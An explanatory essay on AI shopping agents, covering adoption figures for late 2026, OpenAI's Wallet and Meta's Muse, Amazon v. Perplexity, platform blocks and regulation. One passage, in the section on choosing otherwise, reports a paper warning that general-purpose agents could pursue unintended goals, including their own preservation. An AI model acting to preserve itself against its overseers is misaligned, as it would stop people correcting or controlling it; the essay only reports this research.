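Language models remove several causes of the earlier failures. Assistants built on them can check what kind of paper a customer means, read reviews and returns policies as well as prices, and go through 28 offers without troubling the customer. Manic (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Is Not The Next Voice Shopping*, argues that voice shopping only "changed the keyboard", while agentic commerce lets the buyer leave the purchase to an agent. That difference is real, but it also supports the sceptics, because people need more trust to delegate a purchase than to make it by voice. Manic also calls agentic commerce unproven.

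The commercial causes remain. Somebody still has to pay for the agent, sellers can still tailor their offers to it, and much of its information about a shop's service comes from the shop itself.

Progress on automatic buying has also been modest. In 1999 mySimon was about to start emailing shoppers when a product fell to a price they had chosen. Amazon's Alexa can now place the order too (Godwin, 2026, *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature*). An update also lets Alexa handle more than 100 shopping chores, such as tracking refunds and managing subscriptions (Sood, 2026, *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*). These features are useful, but they belong to one retailer's assistant, whereas the forecasters of 1999 had imagined independent bots working for the customer.

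*Agentic Commerce is a Collective Hallucination* argues that people should start out disbelieving the next forecast because so many have failed, including those of shops in the metaverse, televisions that sell clothes and refrigerators that order milk. This is a sensible starting point, but the list leaves out successes such as online bill payment. The history is good evidence against a sudden change but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

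### Choosing otherwise

Some critics argue that nobody should build highly autonomous agents, even if buyers want them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI systems by how much control people give up, from those in which a model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those that write and run their own code without human constraints. They conclude that the risks to people grow as users cede control. As a warning, they cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing the report with other warning systems.

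Rising risk is not a decisive objection on its own, because the benefits may rise too. The objection is strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, which is rarely true of shopping. The researchers also object only to full autonomy and favour systems over which people keep some control. An agent that can spend £100 on running shoes, and whose owner can switch it off, is far from fully autonomous. Their argument applies much better to an economy in which agents set their own limits and no one can stop them.

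*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that general-purpose AI agents could pursue goals that people never intended, including their own preservation. The paper proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain what it observes and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, but wouldn't act. It could also serve as a guardrail by checking what other agents propose to do. If a shopper used such a system, it might estimate the chance that a pair of shoes will fit and leave her to buy them.

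The standard reply to Bengio's design is Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools, though it has little force for household shopping. A more practical problem is that someone could turn the adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. The design would therefore also need rules about how people use it.

The general objection to such rules, that coordination is hard, is a serious one for limits on building powerful AI, which would have to bind rival laboratories and governments. Limits on shopping are easier, because a country can regulate sales to its own residents. Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) describes how a consumer group persuaded a Munich court to rule against Amazon's Dash button. Customers couldn't see the price when they pressed it, and Amazon reserved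 the right to change the price and even the brand. Amazon planned to appeal, and denied that the ruling had led it to retire the buttons. Still, the case shows that one group and one court can challenge a form of automatic buying without waiting for other countries to act.

### Who calls it inevitable

Some of the boldest forecasts of an agentic economy come from companies that would profit from one. Visa makes its money from card payments and wants agents to use its network. In December 2025, after partners had completed hundreds of purchases through agents, it declared that 2025 "will be the final year consumers shop and checkout alone" (Visa, 2025). Nine months later its chief executive was more cautious, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

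Such forecasts can also be partly self-fulfilling. Wahba reports that retailers are preparing for what they see as the technology's "inevitable rise". Target's chief executive told analysts that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales, but that the company needed to be at the forefront of any change in how people buy. If each retailer invests because it expects the others to, agents may gain access to many shops before customers have shown much interest in using them.

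A speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Sceptics also have audiences to please. *Agentic Commerce is a Collective Hallucination* addresses people who run retailers' advertising businesses, which agents might threaten. The essay lists everything that must go right for an agent to complete a purchase, gives each item a probability and multiplies them. It says that readers will reach "the same inevitable conclusion" whatever numbers they choose, which is that success is extremely unlikely.

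Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions understates the chance that all of them hold, because the conditions are not independent. Someone who trusts an agent, knows how to use it and has already given it her card meets several of them. If ten conditions each had an 80% chance, the chance of all ten holding would be about 11% if they were independent, but 80% if the same people met all ten.

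The same essay gives a better argument against either kind of inevitability. By 2019, shopping through live video was a $180 billion business in China, about a tenth of online retail. One analyst expected the American market to reach $58 billion by 2025, but it reached only a fraction of that. People in both countries had the technology, but it took a large share of online sales only in China.

### Where delegation would spread

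Together, the objections suggest that people will delegate some kinds of purchase and make others themselves. *You've Been Using Agent-Like Capabilities for Decades* says that delegation speeds up when decisions are frequent, stakes are low, preferences are stable, results are consistent, and errors are easy to spot and reverse. It stalls when a purchase expresses the buyer's identity, trust is fragile, or the buyer still wants to choose. The essay's forecast is that agents will spread quickly in household goods and remain a niche in travel.

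The Dash button met nearly all the favourable conditions and still failed, so meeting them isn't enough. An agent also has to beat whatever the customer already uses. The entries below apply the conditions to a few familiar purchases. They are rough judgements, and individual buyers will differ.

| Purchase | Frequent | Cheap | Reversible | Easy to specify | Likely delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
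| Usual detergent | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Standing instruction |
| Office printer toner | Yes | Fairly | Mostly | Yes | Standing instruction |
| Running shoes | Sometimes | Fairly | With free returns | Partly | Agent prepares, person approves |
| Non-refundable flight | Rarely | No | No | Mostly | Agent prepares, person approves |
| Dress for a wedding | Rarely | Varies | Often | No | Advice |
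| House | Very rarely | No | No | No | Advice |

Subscriptions already cover the purchases at the top, which limits what an agent can add. A subscription fixes the product and the interval, while an agent could wait for a sale, change brands when the price jumps, or skip a delivery while the family is away. Those gains are small for each order, so delegation may well grow through subscriptions and shop assistants that gradually gain more discretion, without most people ever deciding to appoint an agent.

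Free returns, suppliers that cover their agents' mistakes and longer order histories could all lead people to delegate more kinds of purchases, provided that checking the agent's work remains quick and inexpensive. These changes would make little difference to whether people delegate buying a house.

Whether partial adoption would count as an "agentic economy" depends on whether a substantial share of transactions is measured by number or by value. A family might let agents make most of its purchases but still choose its own home, car and holidays, which take much of its money. Agents would then make most of the family's transactions but might account for only a small part of its spending.

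## How much buying do AI agents do today?

AI agents placed well under 1% of online orders in the November 2026 shopping season, although more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. News reports often run together four different quantities:

- people who ask an AI about products, such as a runner who asks a chatbot which shoes suit flat feet and then buys a pair in town, or buys nothing;
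- visits that an AI sends to shops, as when she clicks a link in the chatbot's answer;
- purchases completed in a chat, where she pays without leaving the conversation;
- purchases an agent makes without approval, under a standing instruction.

### Asking and clicking

Asking an AI about products is now common. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task. Before the Black Friday weekend, the National Retail Federation, an American trade body, found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use it (Bisaha, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 2026). In a survey by the company Impact, the figure for the whole season was 69%. Respondents mostly wanted help finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions (EMARKETER, *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI*, 2026).

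Those two surveys measured plans. More than half of shoppers actually used AI on Black Friday, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, found that only one in five started their shopping with AI that week, according to Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). Evidently, many people consult an AI at some point without starting there.

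Adobe, whose analytics software tracks visits to American retail sites, counts a visit as AI traffic when a shopper clicks through from a chatbot or an AI browser. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that these visits rose 91% in a year and 1,373% in two years. These figures imply that visits grew almost eightfold between 2024 and 2025 and then nearly doubled, with each year adding about the same number of visits. Salesforce measured a 123% rise in AI referrals, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026).

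It's hard to tell what share of retail this makes up. Adobe credits paid search with 31.5% of Cyber Monday's online revenue and social media with 4.5%, but for AI it reports only growth and per-visit comparisons. Visitors from AI were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier. This doesn't show that AI persuaded them, because someone who has already settled on a pair of running shoes, with or without AI's help, is closer to buying than someone who tapped an advertisement.

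Agents also visit shops without a person clicking anything. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from AI shopping agents on the shop platform commercetools quadrupled in a month. This traffic can grow much faster than sales, because an agent that checks thirty shops for one pair of shoes makes thirty visits and at most one purchase.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

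In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from participating shops inside ChatGPT. By March 2026 the company had withdrawn it.

Accounts differ on why Walmart left. Mintel says it was because fewer shoppers completed their purchases in the chat. Melissa Bridgeford, who runs the shopping-agent company Wizard Commerce, said that OpenAI changed course and that this caused Walmart and other early retailers to leave (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Bridgeford competes with OpenAI and has an interest in calling the launch a fumble. Both accounts could be partly true, if weak sales discouraged both OpenAI and Walmart.

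Bridgeford also said that when users asked ChatGPT about a type of product, such as ski gloves, it recommended specific products only 9% of the time. If that is right, many conversations never got as far as a product the user could buy. Other speakers at the same June event blamed security checks, missing standards and retailers that blocked outside agents.

OpenAI's next attempt relied on agents. On 29 September 2026 it announced Dots, personal agents that can browse the web and act for their users, and on 13 November it launched ChatGPT Wallet so that Dots could pay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

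1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. She approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This also creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which stands in for her card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the shop ever sees the real card details.

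OpenAI built the Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first it offered the Wallet only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US cards, saying it wanted to start small and learn from real use. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now. It warned that some websites and fraud systems would block agents' purchases, sometimes unintentionally.

The agent prepares each purchase, but the runner who uses the Wallet still approves every pair of shoes. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy without approving each purchase, within limits on spending, categories or dates. On 2 December it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), which describes Dots as buying through whatever accounts their users connect.

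### What agents bought in November 2026

Meta's free personal agent, Muse, reached the public first, in September. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Faisal's *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (2026) reports that downloads had passed 20 million by the end of November.

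The most detailed count of purchases comes from Forter, a fraud-prevention company that screens orders for online shops. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent handled from finding the product to paying for it. In the week of Black Friday, Muse placed 53% of these orders, Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

Agents placed 80% of these orders by filling in the shop's own web pages. The other 20% went through a commerce protocol, a standard connection that gives an agent access to a shop's checkout. ChatGPT and Google buy this way, so the 20% is the closest available current figure for purchases completed in a chat. In early September, before Muse appeared in Forter's data, protocols handled 85% of agents' orders.

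Agents' share of all buying is tiny on every estimate. Stripe, a payments company whose digital wallet Link serves many agents, recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same days in 2025 it had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds (Landymore 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). The agent orders equal about 0.05% of that amount. OpenAI was not yet using Link for agent purchases in October (Konrad 2026, *Data*), so Stripe's agent total may leave out ChatGPT's orders.

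Manic estimates that agents place one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives a higher but still small estimate of 0.4% of online transactions, or one in 250, and 0.2% of their value. Those shares imply that agents' orders are smaller than average, whereas Forter found them more than twice as large as direct purchases, at $218 against $98. At least one of the shares must therefore rest on different data.

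The growth rates sound much more impressive. Forter found that agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Agents' spending through Stripe reached 115 times its 1 September level, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). But if spending rose 115-fold to reach $20 million over a weekend, it probably started at some tens of thousands of dollars a day. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, reported only 3.3 times the agent sales of the previous Black Friday, and Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, notes that nobody has put a dollar figure on them. Shopify may have counted a broader set of sales in 2025. 虎嗅网 warns that better detection of agents can also raise growth figures.

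In early and mid-November, flights, accommodation and other travel made up over 40% of agents' spending through Stripe. Retail overtook travel on Black Friday, with 63%. The early figures count against the forecast that travel would remain a niche for agents, and against the idea that people would start with detergent. Forter's average agent order for travel was $509. So far, this fits better with the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that agents would appear first in high-stakes markets, although a few large orders raise the average. Only about a tenth of agents' orders were over $500, and a quarter were under $50.

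A person evidently approved many of these purchases. When Muse pays through Link, the user approves each purchase in the chat, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). Users also approve each purchase made with the ChatGPT Wallet. None of the November counts separates approved purchases from unapproved ones, but the unapproved ones are probably a small part of the 0.4% or less that agents placed. The counts may also miss purchases made by Amazon's auto-buy feature, which works inside Amazon's own shop.

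### What people say they would allow

Several surveys have asked, in rather different words, whether people would let an AI pay. They include those reported in Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, TechRadar's *Would you let AI make purchases for you?* (a survey by the marketing company Omnisend), and PaymentsJournal's *Agentic Commerce Faces Many Hurdles Before It Reaches Maturity* (a survey by the consultancy Javelin).

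| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, in April | An agent completing a purchase and paying autonomously, within limits and rules set in advance | Three-quarters uncomfortable |
| Omnisend, in TechRadar | US shoppers, date not given | AI making purchases for them, even if it secured better deals | 66% would not allow it |
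| Javelin, in PaymentsJournal | People who had not used such a tool, 2025 | Trusting the tool | 40% might be willing |
| Reported by Wahba | Adults, November 2026 | Trusting generative AI to handle transactions for them | 23% do |

The wording of the questions explains some of the spread. People can be uncomfortable with something and still do it, and people who "might be willing" to do something may never do it. The Forrester question is the most informative of the four because it included preset spending limits, the remedy companies usually propose, and most respondents were still uneasy. They worried about losing control, about mistakes and who would pay for them, about how an agent makes decisions, and about their data. Many were happy for an agent to compare products, and some would let it fill a shopping basket.

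Still, these answers are a poor guide to what people will do, because most respondents had never tried what they were judging. The few who had tried it may not be typical either. Christopher Miller, the Javelin analyst, says that if 100 people in a survey of 3,000 have used a tool, they are early adopters and unlikely to behave like the other 2,900.

Surveys also suggest far more willingness to let agents buy things than the sales figures do. If about a quarter of people would let an agent pay, reluctance cannot be the main reason agents place fewer than one order in 200. Some of the willing have no access to a suitable agent, some shops turn agents away, and many people keep to their habits. Forrester compares agents with Apple Pay, which is quick and secure, yet took more than a decade to reach the point where one in four American online adults said they had used it for a purchase in the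 past three months.

Experience can change people's minds, as it did with online bill payment. Over the Black Friday weekend, 41% of the people who bought through agents on Stripe's network were first-time users, so most had done it before. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told the New York Times that consumers "seem to be coming back" to what he described as a three-month-old technology. Stripe profits if they keep using it, and some may have come back because it is new.

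People may also reach full delegation in steps that no survey covers. A runner who has approved ten good purchases may let the agent buy socks without asking, then shoes under £50. She could refuse full autonomy in a survey today and accept something close to it in two years, without there being any one moment when she changed her mind. But one bad order could also send her back to approving every purchase.

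### Businesses and machines

Unease about delegating should matter less in business. Employers already let staff buy from approved suppliers within a budget, without a director's approval for each purchase. Giving an agent the same limits is a smaller change for a firm than for a household, though the firm still needs to know who is responsible for a mistaken order.

Agents also buy things for their own work. An agent researching a market for its user might need a dataset, a software tool or an hour of computing. EconoTimes' *Stripe Lets AI Agents Pay for Software Tools With Link Balances* reports that in December Stripe began letting agents pay for software tools from a Link balance. Mastercard, Visa and Tempo have developed their own systems for payments started by machines. Work-focused agents are among the roughly 200 that Konrad says Link served in October.

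Most of the evidence so far shows companies building ways for agents to pay, and there is little evidence of how much agents spend. Agents could quickly increase the number of transactions while adding little to total sales. A million purchases at half a cent each, for example, would add only $5,000.

### Forecasts and outcomes

On 19 November Salesforce forecast that shoppers worldwide would spend $357 billion online between 24 and 30 November, and that AI and agents would influence 21% of that, or $75.8 billion. Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) described the $75.8 billion as "AI-driven sales". International Business Times compared the forecast with the under 1% of transactions made by agents, and concluded that the technology had fallen short.

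That comparison is unfair to Salesforce, because a sale can be "influenced" by AI when a person sees a recommendation and buys the product herself. But such a broad measure shows little about agents. According to 钛媒体's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026), Salesforce expected influenced sales to grow by 13%, while AI traffic to retail sites was up 104%. Much of the total probably comes from older features, such as product suggestions on shops' own pages. Agents were placing hardly any orders on Black Friday 2025, yet Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending* reports that Salesforce credited AI and agents with influencing $14.2 billion of sales that day.

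Salesforce sells shopping agents to retailers, so it gains when they fear falling behind. Before the season, it said sales were growing seven times as fast at brands with such agents as at brands without them. For the week itself, it said they grew 69% faster, or about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures cover different periods, and neither shows that the agents caused the faster growth, since brands that are already doing well may be quicker to buy new software.

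Adobe, which also sells AI software to retailers, made a narrower forecast that was close to the result. It expected AI traffic on Cyber Monday to rise by 88%, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Tools Are Driving Black Friday Shopping*, and measured a 91% rise. The prediction was fairly easy because Adobe already had most of November's data.

Visa forecast that 2025 would be the last year in which consumers shopped and checked out alone, and it was wrong about checking out. Miller was more accurate, warning in Javelin's 2025 report that agentic commerce would not reach a large scale even within the next year or two. He had no obvious reason to play the technology down, since Javelin sells research to the payments industry and he also told companies that they would "lose out" if they failed to prepare. He also doubted that ChatGPT would remain the leading product as the market matured. Muse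 has already overtaken it on Forter's network, although Miller expected the challenge to come from tools inside shops such as Amazon, Walmart and Target.

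## Can shops and platforms keep AI agents out?

Forter counted more orders from Muse than from any other agent in the week of Black Friday, two months after Amazon began blocking Muse. Even a block by the largest online shop could not stop an agent from buying elsewhere. But if many sellers did the same, agents would have much less to buy.

### Two ways into a shop

An agent can use a shop's website as a person would, or it can use an interface that the shop provides for software. For example, it could send a request for running shoes in a given size and receive the price and stock in reply. A shop that doesn't want agents can decline to build the interface, and a shop that has one can choose which agents may use it.

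An agent can use a shop's website without any arrangement with the shop, but the shop can try to block it. The mildest method is an entry in robots.txt, a public file where a site's owner lists programs that should stay off the site. In 2025 Amazon added the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch live web pages to its file. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that these entries aren't legally binding and that bots can ignore them. A shop can also check the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visitor's browser, but software can send a false one. To catch agents that get past these measures, the shop has to look for behaviour that seems unlike a person's, and stricter checks will block more real customers by mistake.

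An agent that gets in this way is also limited in what it can do. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a caterer whose website has only a basic contact form. An agent can fill in the form but can't negotiate a menu, because nothing on the other side can reply.

### What a seller stands to lose

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Sellers pay to appear where shoppers will notice them, and an agent may pass over a sponsored product without its user seeing it. Amazon disputes that protecting ad revenue is its motive for blocking agents. FindLaw reports that in its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Amazon said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience".

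Sellers also fear losing their direct relationship with customers. A shop that deals with an agent may learn little about the person behind it, and has fewer chances to suggest something else or win that person's loyalty. In Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing*, an industry speaker named Hollister warned airlines not to repeat the mistake of many hotels, which gave online travel agencies too much power decades ago in exchange for quick sales.

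Agents can also make each order more expensive to handle. They remove some of the signals that shops use to spot fraud. An agent that misreads a size chart causes a return, although a careful agent might prevent some returns. Shops also have to pay for the server capacity that agents use when they visit without buying.

However, a shop that refuses agents may lose sales to rivals that accept them. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends partly on how much the shop earns from advertising. Suppose, for illustration, that a shop makes $8 on each order and another $3 from the advertisements a person sees before buying. An agent's order brings no advertising income and costs $1 more to handle, so it is worth $7, against $11 for a person's. If the shop blocks agents, some of their users will come in person and the rest will go elsewhere. Blocking is more profitable as long as the shop loses less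 than about 36% of these users. For a shop with no advertising income, a person's order is worth only $8, so blocking is more profitable only if it loses fewer than one in eight.

A shop with loyal customers and a large advertising business can keep agents out longest. But the share of customers it loses by doing so will probably rise as more rivals let agents in and more people get used to using them to shop.

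### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American court case on keeping agents out concerns Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how it works, and the details turned out to matter a great deal:

1. A user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, and the browser on her own computer loads Amazon's page.
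2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. Her browser carries them out.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Comet Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025.

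Amazon relied on two laws against hacking, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising.

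On 9 March 2026 district court judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding that users' permission was not enough because Amazon had refused permission. She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook had won against Power Ventures, a company that kept using its members' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that her preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold in mid-March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

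Civil liberties groups joined the appeal to raise a broader concern. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalists and researchers from doing work that serves the public.

On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. Chesney had asked whose permission counted, but they first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does so, which they took to mean a person or company, and they considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced". Because the user's browser had contacted Amazon, and Perplexity's servers had not, they concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

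The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could make users criminals for shopping with an AI browser. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that they found Amazon's evidence of harm comparatively weak and abstract. That evidence included the possibility that the Assistant might not find a customer the best price or product.

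Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then returned to the district court, where it filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that was inconsistent with data from its own servers (Constantin, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In August the appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims on the facts at the time, so the district court still has to deal with the rest of the case.

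### How much the ruling protects agents

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the protection may be narrower than the headlines suggest because it depends on the user's own computer contacting the shop. Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud. If that machine contacts shops directly, Meta looks much more like the party accessing them than Perplexity did. The legal risk of the same purchase could therefore depend on where the agent's software runs.

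Amazon may also be able to get much of the protection it wanted from hacking law through contract law. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. An appeals court rejected LinkedIn's hacking argument, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

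Perplexity's users have accepted Amazon's terms, but that contract doesn't automatically bind Perplexity, which made their browser. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether the ruling leaves users, rather than Perplexity, legally exposed. Amazon has little to gain from suing its customers, though it could warn them or close their accounts.

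The judges refused to order Perplexity to stay away from Amazon, but their ruling gave no one a right of access. Amazon remains free to use technical blocks, and it soon began using them.

### Bans and bargains in 2026

Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop. Muse's users saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had already said that it kept passwords in secure storage, where Muse could not see them. Both companies could be right about the passwords, since Meta's systems can store them without the AI model reading them.

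An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app and said such apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is fair, but Amazon has not always asked shops before including them in Buy for Me, its own agent, which buys from other shops' websites for people using Amazon. The Information reports that some shop owners objected because Amazon had listed their products without permission. Amazon replied that they could opt out at any time and that the feature was an experiment meant to help them reach new customers.

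United Airlines went further on 11 November and banned AI agents from booking its flights, saying that they posed security risks and could break federal rules (CBS News 2026, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). The policy also restricts access through travel agencies and comparison sites (Steele 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Schlappig (2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*) notes that its wording is broad enough to cover tools that search for seats bookable with air miles. Travel is a large part of what agents buy, so bans by airlines could restrict agents more than bans by most shops. Airlines can also ban agents at less risk, because travellers on some routes have few alternatives.

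According to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, Shopify's policy requires agents that buy for people to have a human review the order, and it steers developers towards Shopify's own checkout. Under this compromise, shops that use Shopify's software can get the sale while Shopify keeps control of the payment page.

Walmart, Amazon's biggest American rival, tried full cooperation by selling inside ChatGPT. When an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Amazon would join or resist, he answered, "If I were them, I would fight back" (Modern Retail, *The Amazon Effect*, 2025). Walmart's arrangement had ended by March, so Amazon lost little by staying out. OpenAI now publishes guidance for businesses on how to support customers who use agents.

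Amazon has meanwhile become one of OpenAI's largest partners. OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon in November 2025, and three months later Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. The companies agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing products. Amazon also buys advertisements in ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy*, although it blocks ChatGPT from reading its site. In March, Amazon began accepting product feeds from other merchants for Shop Direct, which shows their goods to Amazon's shoppers (Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*).

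These deals make sense if Amazon accepts that people will shop with AI and wants them to do it on Amazon. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that Amazon has signalled openness to working with outside agents. Amazon may therefore be blocking agents partly to negotiate better terms. If so, it could abruptly lift a block once the agent's supplier offers enough money or data.

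### Walled gardens and the web of agents

Rothschild and colleagues distinguish between unscripted and unrestricted communication among agents. Communication is unscripted if agents can discuss anything, without fixed menus or forms, and unrestricted if any agent may deal with any other. Better AI models and technical standards make communication unscripted, but whether it is unrestricted depends on markets and rules. Muse, for example, was able to shop on Amazon, so Amazon had to block it to keep it out.

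They describe two ways the market could develop. In "agentic walled gardens", a few large companies supply agents, perhaps for free, and decide which other agents theirs may deal with, as Apple decides which apps its App Store carries. In a "web of agents", people and businesses control their own agents, and any agent can approach any other, as any browser can open any website.

| | Walled gardens | Web of agents |
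|---|---|---|
| Finding sellers | The owner lists and rates them | Needs shared directories |
| Fraudulent agents | The owner can expel them | Needs shared systems for trust and security |
| Mistakes | The owner may offer insurance | Needs separate arrangements |
| Choice | Only sellers the owner admits | Any seller with an agent |
| Main danger | A few owners take large profits and limit competition | Companies and governments fail to agree on standards |

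A runner who buys shoes through an AI agent might well be safer in a walled garden, where one company controls access. If her shoes never arrived, she could complain to that company, which would know both her and the seller. But the company could also charge sellers heavily for access, and they would pass part of the charge on to her in higher prices. She might also need a second agent for work, with no way for the two to coordinate. On an open web, her agent could approach a small shoemaker that no platform lists, but it would need some other way to check that the shoemaker was not a fraud.

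Advertising could survive in either scenario. Rothschild and colleagues expect sellers to pay for ranking wherever one company dominates how agents find them, including in a web of agents with a dominant directory. Today's platforms have more reason to worry about easier switching, which would make them compete harder and earn less, even if people still need them to handle returns and disputes.

In late 2026, agents still place most of their orders through pages designed for people, often at shops that have never agreed to deal with them, so the market fits neither description. These agents can use almost any shop for now, but any shop can start blocking them at any time. Bans and partnership deals both push the market towards walled gardens. An open web would need sellers to welcome agents from companies they don't control, and the largest sellers have the least reason to do so.

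### A right to send an agent

A law could change those incentives by giving customers a right to send an agent. The closest precedent is in banking, where budgeting apps used to ask customers for their passwords and log in as them, much as shopping agents do now. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which applied from 2018, replaced this with a right of access. With the customer's consent, a licensed firm can read her account or start a payment, and the bank cannot require the firm to sign a contract first. The firm must identify itself, and the bank can refuse access if it has good evidence of fraud. If an unauthorised payment goes through, the bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. In Britain, the CMA also ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface.

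Data portability is a weaker right, since it doesn't entitle an agent to place orders. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain the data they have provided to a company in machine-readable form and take it to another company. The Digital Markets Act, which covers Amazon's marketplace, requires the largest platforms to make such data available continuously. A runner could use these rights to give a new agent her order history, so it wouldn't have to learn her tastes from scratch.

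The comparison with banking is strongest for an account the customer already has, because the bank holds her money and she has an obvious claim to decide who may help her manage it. The comparison is weaker for a shop, which owns its goods and is usually free to choose how to sell them. Requiring every small shop to build an interface for agents would also be expensive, and of little use if most of them want agents' business anyway.

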